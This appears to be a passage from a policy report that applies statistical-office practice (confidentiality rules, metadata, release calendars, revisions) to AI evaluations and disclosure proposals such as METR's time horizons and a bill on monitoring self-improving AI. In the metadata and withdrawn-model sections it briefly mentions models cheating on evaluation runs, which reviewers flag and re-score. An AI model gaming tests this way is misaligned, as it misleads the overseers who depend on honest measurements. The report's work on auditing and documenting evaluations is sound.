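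$$T - x_1 - x_2 \;\ge\; \frac{p}{100}\,x_1$$

The rule is meant to stop the second-largest company from closely estimating the largest one's figure. That company could subtract its own figure from the published total, leaving the largest company's figure plus everybody else's. If everybody else's figures add up to very little, the result is nearly the largest company's figure. The rule therefore requires everybody else's figures to add up to at least *p* per cent of the largest.

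If three companies have 60, 35 and 5 units, the total is 100. The second company can subtract its own 35 and learn that the leader has at most 65, which is only 5 above the true figure. With *p* set at 10, the rule requires a margin of at least 6 (10 percent of 60), so the office has to withhold the total.

| Companies' figures | Total | Total less the two largest | 10% of the largest | Can the office publish the total? |
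|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 35, 5 | 100 | 5 | 6 | No |
| 60, 35, 10 | 105 | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| 40, 30, 30 | 100 | 30 | 4 | Yes |
| 60, 40 | 100 | 0 | 6 | No |

A total covering only two companies always fails the rule, because each can subtract its own figure and get the other's exactly. With three or more, the result depends on how similar the companies are in size. Three developers of similar size would pass, so having few companies does not by itself cause a failure.

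But the rule assumes that each company knows only its own figure, and AI developers publish a good deal about themselves. In the earlier example of companies with 40, 30 and 30, if one of the smaller companies announces its 30 to impress investors, the other can subtract both 30s from the published total and get the leader's exact figure, 40. The statistical office has followed the rule, but its promise of confidentiality no longer protects the leader. Anthropic publishes its own index, which would expose its competitors' figures in the same way if they all reported the same measure.

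EIA's data-centre survey is much less likely to reveal one site's data, because with 1,400 filers no single site is likely to dominate the national figure. But in a county with one giant data centre and two small ones, EIA would have to leave the county's figure blank. It would also have to blank out a second county, since otherwise anyone could work out the first by subtracting the others from the state total. Almost any table about frontier AI developers would have the same problem, and the blanks would fall on the biggest companies, which are the ones people want to know about.

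One solution is to ask companies to waive their anonymity, as statistical offices sometimes do with large firms. But a developer that can refuse has the same veto over publication that OpenAI had over the FrontierMath disclosure.

### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

In late August 2026, Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, announced a bill on AI that builds AI, the subject of Anthropic's index. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists the bill as H.R. 10180 and shows that it has only been introduced. In his office's *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides argues that Washington is "flying blind" about how quickly developers are handing research over to their models.

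The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would require the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to assess trends in AI capability, including the ability to do AI research autonomously. The director could not sign a new agreement to test a developer's models before release unless the developer agreed to disclose, on request, how far it had used AI to build the model. The disclosures could include any metric the company already keeps, an estimate of how much of that use went without human review, and the method behind the estimate. Each evaluation would also have to test whether the model could do AI research autonomously.

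This monitoring scheme asks for records that companies already have, which takes them little work and makes it harder for them to invent numbers for the government. It might also reveal how a figure was produced, but the wording covers the method only for the estimate of unreviewed work, not for the company's own metric. A developer could submit something like Anthropic's 26% without explaining how it defined "leads", unless the director asked. Since companies would submit whatever metrics they already keep, the government also could not add or compare the numbers.

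The bill has neither half of the EIA bargain. Participation in testing stays voluntary, as Harrigan's office emphasised, according to MeriTalk. If a developer refuses the disclosure clause, the main penalty would fall on the evaluators, because the testing centre would have to give up evaluating that developer's model altogether and the government would know less than before.

The bill also does not protect companies that agree. It contains no confidentiality clause and no limit on what officials may do with the answers, so a developer would have to rely on its agreement and on existing trade-secret law. Anonymous reports that the testing centre's staff have been asked to brief a White House office informally would make any company's lawyers nervous about relying on those. A CIPSEA-style pledge would be easy to draft, but the same officials decide how to respond when a model looks dangerous,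 and the pledge would require them to ignore what companies had told them when making that decision.

### Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposals

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). At the time, a White House task force under Jay Clayton was working out how the government should deal with developers. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) had set out detailed terms for this kind of disclosure two months earlier.

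The August blueprint covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These companies would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their research, and an extra report within four business days of any major change. ARI borrowed this schedule from the reports that listed companies file with the US securities regulator.

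ARI is much more careful than the bill about what the numbers measure. Each filing would center on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work, which computer logs record. An auditor can't check a researcher's sense of how much time AI saved her. ARI would accept self-estimated figures only as a supplement, and Anthropic's index, which uses Claude as the rater, would probably count as self-estimated. Companies would also report what share of the AI's output a person had examined, and whether the volume left reviewers enough time to assess it properly.

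The protections partly match EIA's. Filings would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the government would publish only aggregate reports and summaries of the safety and oversight category. ARI promises that no developer would be penalized for "a truthful disclosure alone", and it protects companies that correct their own mistakes in good faith.

The word "alone" matters because a company's filing could still lead the regulator to demand more reports, open an examination or tighten the next round of safety standards. It could also count as evidence about whether the company had followed its own safety framework, which ARI would make binding. Suppose a developer's framework requires extra security once AI does half of its research, and the developer reports a share of 55% without having added that security. The regulator could not punish the developer for the filing, but it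 could use the filing to discover the missing security and punish that. A company near such a threshold therefore has a strong incentive to classify doubtful work as human-led.

ARI accepts this and relies on inspection. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements and missing records, and examiners could look at the underlying logs. This is closer to how Texas is auditing its data centres than to how EIA surveys them, and it is probably the better choice for a few very large companies. The government could inspect five developers, though it could never inspect 121,000 employers, and it wants to know about each developer individually.

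The aggregate report is the weak part of the plan. ARI wants the rules to cover only "a handful" of developers, so many of the published totals would fail the p-percent rule. The regulator would have to withhold those totals or risk exposing the companies it had promised to protect. Either way, the public would learn little about automation from the filings. Congress could instead require each developer to publish a few audited figures under its own name, using the same definitions and on the same day. Those figures would no longer be confidential, but nobody could use one company's public claims to work out another's confidential data.

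## Documented methods and metadata

Even if every frontier developer published audited figures under the same definitions, readers would need to know how each developer produced its figures, because small differences in method can change a score substantially. LLaMA 65B, a model Meta released in 2023, has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the testers used different test harnesses. A reader who saw only the two scores could not tell whether one team had made a mistake.

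Statistical offices publish metadata, which is structured information about what a figure measures, how the office produced it and how far readers can trust it. Structural metadata describes the layout of the data, reference metadata describes concepts, methods and quality, and process metadata records how the office produced a particular figure.

| Kind | US unemployment rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
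| Structural | Each row is a month, and the number is a percentage of the labour force | Each row is a model, and the number is a length of time in minutes |
| Reference | Definition of "unemployed", sample of about 60,000 households, margin of error | Definition of the 50% horizon, how METR timed people, the 16-hour limit |
| Process | This month's response rate and seasonal factors | The harness METR used for this model, and the runs it re-scored for cheating |

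A producer can reuse its reference metadata for years but must write new process metadata for every release, so process metadata is the easiest kind to neglect.

### The standards that statistical offices share

Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange (SDMX) is a standard for sending figures between agencies. The IMF, the UN, Eurostat and several other international bodies sponsor it. Before exchanging data, the agencies agree on a list of dimensions, such as country, sex, age group and month, and on a code for every possible value of each. The unemployment rate of French women aged 25 to 54 in March then has its own combination of codes, so Eurostat's computers can file it correctly without anyone reading a covering note.

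Eurostat's template for describing statistical figures is the Single Integrated Metadata Structure (SIMS). Eurostat created it in 2013 by merging a template for statisticians reporting on quality with one that explained methods to users (*European Statistical System handbook for quality and metadata reports 2020 edition*, 2020). Statisticians now have to record each fact only once. SIMS has 19 main headings, from contact details to revisions, all derived from concepts in the SDMX glossary (Morente-Oria, *SIMS*, 2025). The European Commission recommends that member states use the headings but does not require it. Eurostat's handbook includes real reports as models and points out the faults in some weak ones.

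Archives that store survey files often use the Data Documentation Initiative (DDI) standard to document each variable. A DDI file records the wording of a question, who was asked it and what each code means, including the code for "refused". A researcher can then use the survey decades later, when the people who ran it have retired.

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's Generic Statistical Business Process Model (GSBPM) divides the production of statistics into eight phases: specifying needs, designing, building, collecting, processing, analysing, disseminating and evaluating. An office that documents its work this way can trace an error in a figure to the phase where it arose. It would report a survey's response rate as a property of the result under SIMS, but record it under collection in GSBPM.

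### The IMF standard and the Mexican crisis

The IMF's Special Data Dissemination Standard, which covers what a country tells the public, grew out of the Mexican crisis. In December 1994 Mexico devalued the peso and let it float, and the currency lost more than half its value over the following months. The IMF had been receiving data on Mexico's international reserves, the foreign currency a central bank can use to defend its exchange rate, two to three months late. Investors also lacked timely figures. Reichmann (2016), in *Progress Through Crises*, a background paper for the IMF's evaluation office, does not count poor data among the main causes of the crisis but argues that the delays prevented an early warning.

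The IMF had no legal power to make its members publish anything, so in April 1996 it approved a voluntary standard for countries that borrow on international markets. A country that subscribes agrees to publish 17 categories of data at set frequencies. The IMF's *Revisions to the Special Data Dissemination Standard* also requires metadata explaining how the country compiles the data. The IMF posts these explanations and the release calendars on a public website, and can remove a country that stops complying. Lenders would notice the removal, which gives governments a reason to comply.

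The IMF's directors did not want to certify countries' figures, and quality was difficult to judge. They settled on two things that outsiders could check: whether a country had published its sources and methods, and whether it had published the components of its totals. For everything else, the IMF relied on what countries declared about themselves.

The Asian crisis of 1997 exposed the weakness in that arrangement. The Bank of Thailand was defending its currency with forward swaps, which committed its reserves without reducing the reported total. It did not disclose the swaps even to the IMF, whose officials concluded that the pressure had passed. The published reserves figure was accurate by its own definition, but that definition left out the forward commitments. In 1999 the IMF added a template with fixed lines for such commitments, and in 2001 it introduced a framework for assessing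 data quality. Its directors wanted outside evaluations to come after countries' self-assessments.

AI developers' documentation could fail in the same way. An accurate account of o3's FrontierMath evaluation in late 2024 could have omitted that OpenAI had the problems and solutions. A fixed field on the form for who has seen the test would have forced OpenAI to disclose this, lie or leave the field conspicuously blank.

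### A record for Claude Opus 4.6

On 20 February 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its time horizon page. The record below documents that measurement in a SIMS-style form, with a few extra fields that AI testing needs but a labour force survey doesn't. The last column shows whether a reader can fill in each field from METR's page.

| Field | Entry | On METR's page? |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | METR, with no named person responsible for the series | Partly |
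| Last update | First published 20 February 2026, corrected 3 March | Yes |
| Concept and unit | Length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time | Yes |
| Value | 14.5 hours at first, about 12 hours after the correction | Yes, on the chart |
| Tasks | 228 self-contained tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with automatic scoring | Partly: most tasks are private |
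| Human baselines | Professionals with about five years' experience, working without prior context; expert estimates where timings are unreliable | Yes |
| Test harness | METR chooses one after a trial on practice tasks, from options including ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex | **No: choice for this model missing** |
| Attempts per task | Six independent runs, up to a limit on time and tokens (the units of text a model processes) | Partly: limits missing |
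| Model access | A public model | **No: reasoning level and any early access missing** |
| Cheating | Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide how to re-score them | **No: number of runs missing** |
| Statistical model | Logistic curve, with the analysis code and raw data available | Yes |
| Interval | 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours at first publication | Yes, on the chart |
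| Known errors | A mistake in the curve-fitting, since corrected; measurements above 16 hours unreliable; horizon 40% lower without the public tasks | Partly: the last is elsewhere |

METR's documentation is good by the standards of the field. A reader can find the concept, the human timings and the statistical method in an afternoon, and can rerun the calculation from the raw data. Nearly all the missing information is process metadata. METR explains how it usually chooses a harness and reviews cheating, but not what it did in this case. A determined reader might recover some of this from the data files, but an official or journalist probably wouldn't try.

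The harness is the most serious omission, because changing it substantially changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. METR must know which harness was used, since its staff chose it and ran the test. Filling in the three bold fields would take a few minutes at the end of an evaluation that typically lasts one to two weeks.

The record would also help readers learn of warnings added after a figure was published. METR did not post its warning about measurements above 16 hours until 8 May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the interval for Opus 4.6 lies above that limit. Someone who had copied the February figure would have no reason to return to the page and see the warning, unless every quotation of the figure linked to a record that METR kept current.

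### What AI evaluators document

The best-known checklist for AI benchmarks is *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024), which has 46 criteria drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. Some of the criteria are basic, such as whether the benchmark's developers report the score that random guessing would get, or name a person to contact. At least two reviewers graded each of 24 benchmarks, 16 of them for general-purpose models, from 0 to 15 on every criterion. Quality varied widely. Most benchmarks were published without reports of statistical significance, and most had results that others could not easily replicate.

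BetterBench grades the test but not how people run it. MMLU could have met all 46 criteria and still produced two different LLaMA scores, because the difference arose during testing.

Two projects in 2026 set out to document the results themselves. Batzner and colleagues built a common file format, the nearest thing AI has to SDMX. It has fields for who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and whether a high score is good or bad. If a setting is missing, the format shows that instead of filling in a default. The team found 31 incompatible formats in results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, and wrote software to convert the common ones. When two records conflict, the team keeps both, so the LLaMA scores appear side by side with the difference in harness shown.

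The other project, *Evaluation Cards* by Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), is closer to SIMS. It combines descriptions of the benchmarks with results from the common format, and displays them in one version for researchers and another for policy readers. The team used it to audit about 102,000 published results:

- 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.
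- The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the team's template asks for.
- 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.
- Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a result, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the settings and the developers had filled in none.

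The first two figures probably overstate the problem. Software collected much of the information, and it may have missed settings that a developer had described in the appendix of a paper. Developers can fairly be criticized for putting settings there, though, since a statistical office doesn't expect its users to search appendices. A European statistical office also fills in its own SIMS report, whereas here outsiders are reconstructing the reports from whatever the companies and testers published.

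Many academic papers omit something simpler, the date of the test. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates, of which 18,574 tested a model and met their other criteria. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare each tested model with the best one available at the time. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, about a third larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

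Only 18.4% of the papers examined in full text stated when the testing took place, so the headline gap depends on estimated dates. For the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline gap. Careful authors may also test better models, or the estimated dates may be wrong, but it is impossible to tell which without the missing dates.

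Gringras and Salahshoor also looked at how the papers described what they had tested. Among papers on models that can reason before answering, 21.2% of the full texts disclosed whether reasoning was turned on. In 52.5% of the abstracts, the conclusions were about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. A doctor who reads that "AI fails at diagnosis" may be reading about a cheap model from two years earlier with its reasoning off. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so their study does not establish that a newer model would have passed.

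VERSIO-AI is a proposed 13-item checklist centred on which model researchers tested and how they set it up. Its developers want journals to enforce it and funders to require it. Medical journals already have reporting checklists for clinical trials involving AI, but those don't cover the most common kind of study, in which researchers give an off-the-shelf chatbot a set of questions. VERSIO-AI was a draft open for comment when it was released.

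The little evidence available suggests that safety research is poorly documented too. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each of eight principles. Every paper scored zero on the principle covering full reporting of failures, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a public channel for corrections. Because the principle bundles these practices, the zeros don't show which of them an individual paper lacked. The papers averaged about 0.4 on looking after published materials, which includes numbering versions and naming a maintainer.

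Eight papers chosen by hand can't represent a field, and one of them dates from 2017, long before most authors thought about versioning. Navaie did most of the scoring himself. A second person scored three of the papers and agreed with him on 83% of the marks, so others can probably apply the rubric, but nobody outside the project has tried it.

### Keeping the test secret and the method open

The main objection to full documentation is that developers can train on published tasks, which makes the test useless. This objection is right about the tasks themselves.

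Statistical offices publish their questionnaires but keep each respondent's answers confidential. AI evaluators have to do nearly the opposite, publishing each model's score and hiding the questions. Price statistics are a closer parallel, because an office publishes its formula and the kinds of goods it covers but keeps the names of the shops confidential. In Argentina, the commerce secretary tried to get those names from the statisticians. An official who knew the shops could press them to hold their prices down, much as a developer who knows METR's tasks could train a model to pass them.

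Without releasing a single private task, an evaluator could publish:

- the number of tasks in each field and band of length, and how many of them people have actually attempted against the clock;
- the result of every run, under anonymous task labels;
- the harness, the reasoning level and the limits on time and tokens;
- the number of runs that reviewers re-scored for cheating;
- every organisation that has had access to the tasks, and on what terms;
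- a digital fingerprint of the whole suite.

METR already publishes run data, which let Nguyen and Fithian refit its curves without METR's help. It could also publish a fingerprint, or hash, of its task files before testing a model. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and changing one letter in the file produces a different string. An auditor who later saw the tasks could then confirm that nobody had swapped the hard ones for easy ones. Navaie recommends fingerprints for research materials generally.

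The list of organisations matters because testing a model can expose the tasks. To test a model that a company hosts, METR has to send the tasks to the company's servers. For openly available models, it looks for a hosting company that will keep no data, which it requires for its private tasks. Readers can't check that a host deletes the tasks, but with the list they would know which companies to ask about if a model later did suspiciously well.

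Evaluators also need rules for what they withhold, or they could use secrecy to hide a poor test. Navaie suggests four levels of release: fully public, public with sensitive parts removed, available to vetted outsiders, and public after a delay. A committee with at least one outside member would approve each restriction. The committee would publish its members' names and log the type of material withheld and a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction. METR could open its current suite to vetted outsiders and publish tasks after it retires them, although the old tasks would still help developers practice for similar new ones.

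Vetted access would be worth the trouble because statistics about a test don't show whether its questions are good. FrontierMath contained errors that most outsiders couldn't find because they couldn't see the problems. Witkin's complaint that METR's tasks are unrealistic is also hard to settle from a table of task lengths and subjects. A few experienced programmers with no stake in the result could read the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publish their opinions.

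### When the model has been withdrawn

Even with documentation, outsiders can't repeat the test because they don't have the private tasks. Once a developer withdraws a model, they also lose access to the model.

BLS can't repeat last November's payroll survey, but it keeps the employers' returns, and tax records later give it a nearly complete count of jobs to compare with its estimate. Evaluators never get a fuller count of a withdrawn model's abilities. Their best substitute for the employers' returns is a transcript of every run, including what the model wrote and which tools it used. Batzner and colleagues' format has an optional file for this. Evaluators would have to keep transcripts of private tasks confidential, but an auditor with access could check whether METR correctly identified which of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs involved cheating, and recalculate the horizon.

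A transcript can't show what the model would have done in a different setup. OpenAI showed that ARC Prize's harness had held Sol back, but it could do so only because it still had the model and could replay the public games with different settings. If OpenAI had already withdrawn Sol and ARC Prize had kept all the games private, the lower score would have stood.

A developer could keep its retired models running for accredited testers. That would cost money, and the developer would decide who was accredited unless a law or contract gave that choice to someone else. Without that access, the evaluator has to complete the record while the model is still on sale. METR can still add the harness, the reasoning level and the number of re-scored runs to its entry for Claude Opus 4.6. If it does so before Anthropic retires the model, other researchers will have time to test whether those choices mattered.

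## Release calendars and revisions

A producer can document a figure fully and still mislead people by choosing when to publish it or by changing it later without telling anyone. Statistical offices guard against this by announcing release dates before they know the results and by following a published procedure for revisions.

### Fixing the date before the result

At 10 a.m. Washington time on Friday 28 August 2026, BLS published an estimate of how far its payroll survey had drifted from employers' tax records. In the same release, *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), BLS scheduled the final version for February 2027. Statbel, Belgium's statistical office, puts planned revisions in its public release calendar where it can, according to its *Revision policy*. The European Statistics Code of Practice requires offices to publish a standard time of day for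 releases and to give all users access at the same moment.

A government that controlled release dates could publish good unemployment figures just before an election and hold back bad ones until afterwards. It could also release an embarrassing number on a busy news day, or stop publishing it. When release dates are published in advance, a missing release is obvious. A federal shutdown disrupted the collection and publication of payroll data in late 2025 (Decker 2026, *Measuring Payroll Employment*). Anyone with the calendar could see which reports were late, and the shutdown explained why.

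Simultaneous release stops people from trading on a figure before others have seen it. BLS failed at this on 21 August 2024, when it published a figure about half an hour after the scheduled time of 10 a.m. In the meantime, at least three banks telephoned BLS and got the number from its staff.

It is harder to deny officials early access, because governments want to prepare their response. The European code allows early access if the statistical office limits and controls it and tells the public. In Britain, ministers wrote the rules on early access, but in July 2017 the head of the ONS stopped giving them early access to ONS figures. American presidents still get the jobs figures the evening before release. On 1 June 2018, about an hour before the release, President Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to the numbers. Traders guessed correctly that they were good, and the dollar rose.

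A calendar cannot make a figure true. Argentina's statistical office published its discredited price index every month for years.

### When AI scores come out

Frontier developers publish a model's scores on the day they launch it. They choose the day, the tests and the rival models in the comparison, and an independent result may follow months later or not at all. OpenAI announced o3's score on FrontierMath four months before an independent score was available.

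METR, an independent body, also has no release calendar, and it updates its page irregularly. The update log has a 72-day gap in spring 2025 and entries on two consecutive days in February 2026. METR tells readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. It gives priority to models it is assessing for risks from autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity.

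Limited staff explain much of this, and METR is open about it. The more serious problem is its rule of publishing once it has an estimate it trusts, which makes publication depend partly on the result. METR has the most trouble getting such estimates for models near the top of its suite, so the rule is most likely to leave out the strongest models, which readers most want to know about. When a model is missing, an outsider can't tell whether METR lacked time, lacked access, or got a number it didn't trust.

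METR could follow a calendar without having to publish bad estimates. It could commit to listing, on a fixed date, every model that met a stated cut-off, with either a value or the reason there isn't one. The payroll survey uses a similar cut-off for every employer, the pay period that includes the 12th of the month.

Early access also works differently in AI, because the company being measured often gets it. An employer doesn't see the jobs report before publication, but OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator that relies on confidential information will almost always have to show the company a draft, but it could set the length of the review in advance and publish a list of the offices that read the draft. These precautions will matter more once developers' shares trade publicly, because anyone who reads a draft will know something that investors would pay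 for.

### Three kinds of revision

Eurostat divides revisions by their cause and by how much warning users can expect:

| Kind | Usual cause | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Late or updated source data, re-estimated seasonal factors | Part of the regular production cycle |
| Major | A census or other infrequent source, a new base year, a changed definition or method | Planned and announced in advance |
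| Unscheduled | An error that the office or somebody else has found | Usually none |

The *Guidelines on communication of major statistical revisions in the European Union*, signed in July 2007 by the chairman of a committee of European statisticians and central bankers, ask for at least a quarter's notice for annual and quarterly series and a month's notice for monthly ones. The announcement must give the main reasons, the expected date, and the variables and periods affected. On the day of the revision, the statistical office must publish enough documentation for users to reassess the economy, including a rough estimate of the effect on the main totals and a warning about any break in the series.

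Announcing a new method in advance gives critics time to object before the first results appear. It also makes it harder for a government to change methods in the same week that the old one would have produced embarrassing figures.

Errors cannot be announced in advance, so Statbel publishes the corrected result as soon as it has calculated and checked it. Where relevant, it also removes the wrong figures from its website and tells users. Removing them stops people from copying them but makes it harder to see how large the mistake was. Offices solve this by keeping vintages, the values of a figure as they stood on each publication date. For example, BLS publishes a table of every revision to total employment since 1979, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

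### How large and in which direction

With two vintages, anyone can calculate a revision. *Revisions Analysis*, a tutorial on the subject, defines it as the later value *L* minus the earlier, preliminary value *P*:

$$R_t = L_t - P_t$$

For figures in levels, such as the number of jobs, statisticians usually divide the result by *L* to get a percentage. Two averages over *n* periods then describe how good the first estimates were:

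$$\text{mean revision} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} R_t \qquad \text{mean absolute revision} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |R_t|$$

The mean revision shows bias. If it is well above zero, the first estimates are usually too low. The mean absolute revision ignores the signs and shows size. Eurostat's estimates of growth in the euro area's GDP for 2018 show why both are necessary:

| Quarter of 2018 | After 30 days (%) | After 100 days (%) | Revision (points) |
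|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.488 | 0.438 | −0.050 |
| Second | 0.425 | 0.502 | +0.077 |
| Third | 0.271 | 0.259 | −0.012 |
| Fourth | 0.271 | 0.306 | +0.035 |

The mean revision is about 0.01 points because upward and downward revisions nearly cancel. The mean absolute revision is about 0.04 points, so a typical first estimate was off by four times as much as the mean suggests. Neither is alarming when the economy is growing by about 0.3% a quarter.

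The first and third monthly estimates of US jobs have differed by an average of 51,000 in either direction since 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service. The mean revision was upward by 9,000, so the first estimates were slightly too low on average. But Decker finds that revisions to private employment have been persistently negative in recent years.

### Why the US jobs figures change

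BLS has only 10 to 16 days to collect employers' answers before its first estimate. In 2024, 60.4% of participating employers had replied by then, rising to 89% by the second estimate and 90.9% by the third. Private employers who reply late have nothing obvious in common, but government employers are often late. Government employers accounted for nearly half of the large May and June revisions in 2025, mostly through employment in public education.

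BLS also re-estimates its seasonal factors every month, and a new factor changes the figure even if no employer changes its answer. Decker attributes about two-thirds of the monthly revisions from 2021 to 2024 to these factors, but less than a tenth of those in 2025. The average revision grew from 0.028% of private employment in 2015 to 2019 to 0.065% in 2020 to 2025.

These monthly revisions stop after the third estimate, but by then another kind of error has begun to build up. Each month BLS calculates how fast payrolls grew among employers who reported in both that month and the one before, then applies that rate to the previous total. If the rate is a little too high, the new total is too high, and the next month's calculation starts from that total. New businesses are also hard to count because they can't enter the sample until at least a year after they hire their first employee. BLS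 fills the gap with a model of business openings and closures.

Each year, BLS replaces its survey-based job total for March with an almost complete count from the unemployment-insurance tax records that nearly all US employers file with their states. BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) calls this a "once-a-year re-anchoring". BLS usually calls the result a "benchmark revision", a term unrelated to AI benchmarks. It then spreads the correction over the previous year in equal monthly steps, so the April before gets one-twelfth of it, May gets two-twelfths, and so on up to the full correction in March.

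The benchmark revision for March 2025 was unusually large. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) put it at −911,000 jobs, or −0.6%. That estimate was published on 9 September, five weeks after President Trump dismissed the commissioner. The final figure, in February 2026, was −862,000, or −0.5%. Over the previous ten years, the average revision, ignoring sign, was 0.2%.

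| Employment in | Preliminary revision | Final revision | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | −818,000 | −598,000 | +220,000 |
| March 2025 | −911,000 | −862,000 | +49,000 |
| March 2026 | −79,000 | Due February 2027 | |

The March 2024 figures come from HR Brew (2025) and BLS, and the three banks got the preliminary number by telephone. Preliminary figures give users advance notice of what is coming, but BLS does not put them into its official series.

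The revision of −862,000 jobs is only half a percent of total employment, but people watch the monthly change. Spread over twelve months, it lowers reported growth by about 72,000 jobs a month, enough in most months to turn a healthy report into a weak one.

BLS traced the March 2025 error mainly to two sources. Some businesses had reported more jobs to the survey than to the tax authorities, and businesses that didn't answer the survey had fewer jobs than those that did. Decker's later breakdown supports this, since he attributes only 14% of the private-sector revision to the model of openings and closures. The survey's response rate fell from about 58% before 2020 to 43% in 2024, so large revisions may well return. The preliminary revision for March 2026 is encouraging at −79,000 jobs, or 0.1%, but one small revision doesn't show that BLS has solved the problem.

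When BLS re-anchors the survey, it uses tax records to set the level of employment each March, but not to correct the pattern of the months in between. If the survey wrongly recorded a bad July and a good August, Decker notes, those errors largely stay in the series permanently.

### Four AI corrections

**METR's time horizons.** METR's calculation originally contained a penalty on steep curves. It chose each model's horizon and slope to maximise

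$$C \times (\text{fit to the results}) - \beta^2$$

with *C* set to 10. The *β²* term pulled the slope towards zero and flattened every curve. A flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%, which for the strongest models lengthened the time horizon. On 3 March 2026 METR raised *C* to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

The correction cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours, as reported by Aigazine, to 11 hours 59 minutes. This revision of about −2.5 hours is −21% of the later value and −17% of the earlier one. METR describes the effect on recent models as a decrease of up to 20%, and anyone comparing that figure with official revisions has to check which value is the denominator. If horizons double every four months, roughly their recent pace, the correction equals about a month of progress, and the original 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours spans about sixteen months.

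METR found the mistake, corrected it and announced it within two weeks of publishing the Opus 4.6 figure. It added a line to the update log and posted a thread on social media, and later published an explanation with a chart of every model's horizon before and after the correction. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also lists the correction among the quarter's work. By Eurostat's classification this was an unscheduled revision, and METR handled it about as well as a statistical office would. The one weakness is that the log entry omits the old values, so readers of the main page have to look elsewhere to learn how much the figures changed.

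The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) first reported a best frontier score of 0.37%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. A revised version on 20 April reported 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The difference is a change in the best score, not a revision to either model's score.

A model's score on each level is the human baseline's number of actions divided by the model's, squared. At launch the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records a switch to the median player on 14 April. If the second-best player needs 20 actions on a level, the median player 30 and a model 60, the switch raises the model's score for that level from (20/60)², or 11%, to (30/60)², or 25%, even though the model's moves are the same.

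ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says the baseline was changed because the old one rewarded luck, since one unusually efficient player could set the standard. ARC Prize also raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115% of the human baseline. Under the old cap, people who comfortably beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%, because their other levels couldn't make up for the bad one.

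These are sensible reasons, and the new baseline probably matches what most people mean by human performance. But this was a major revision by Eurostat's definition, and the changelog presents the new rules as already in force. On the same day, ARC Prize replaced the versions of fifteen public games. *Workspace Optimization* (2026), a research paper that uses the games, warns that comparisons across that date mix up differences in agent quality, game content and scoring rules. It uses the length of the human solution to measure difficulty, and finds that eleven of the fifteen games became harder by more than 2%. That reading is uncertain, because the baseline also moved from the second-best player to the median, which would lengthen the human solution even for an unchanged game.

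ARC Prize documented its changes well, listing the old and new version of each of the fifteen games so that a researcher can say exactly which one an agent played. It could have separated the effects by scoring the same runs under both the old and new rules. Statbel tries to do this when it changes a method, either by publishing both versions for an overlap period or by recalculating the old series.

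In June 2026 Epoch AI announced that it had found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems and published a corrected second version. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Some of the errors may not have affected any score, but an error in the answer key can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. Epoch numbered the corrected version, so readers can tell old scores from new ones if the people quoting them include the version number.

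**OpenAI and SWE-bench.** SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI helped select in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI said it no longer considered the benchmark a useful measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests, which rejected correct solutions. This comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, not counting any faults in the problems OpenAI didn't audit. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that endorsement.

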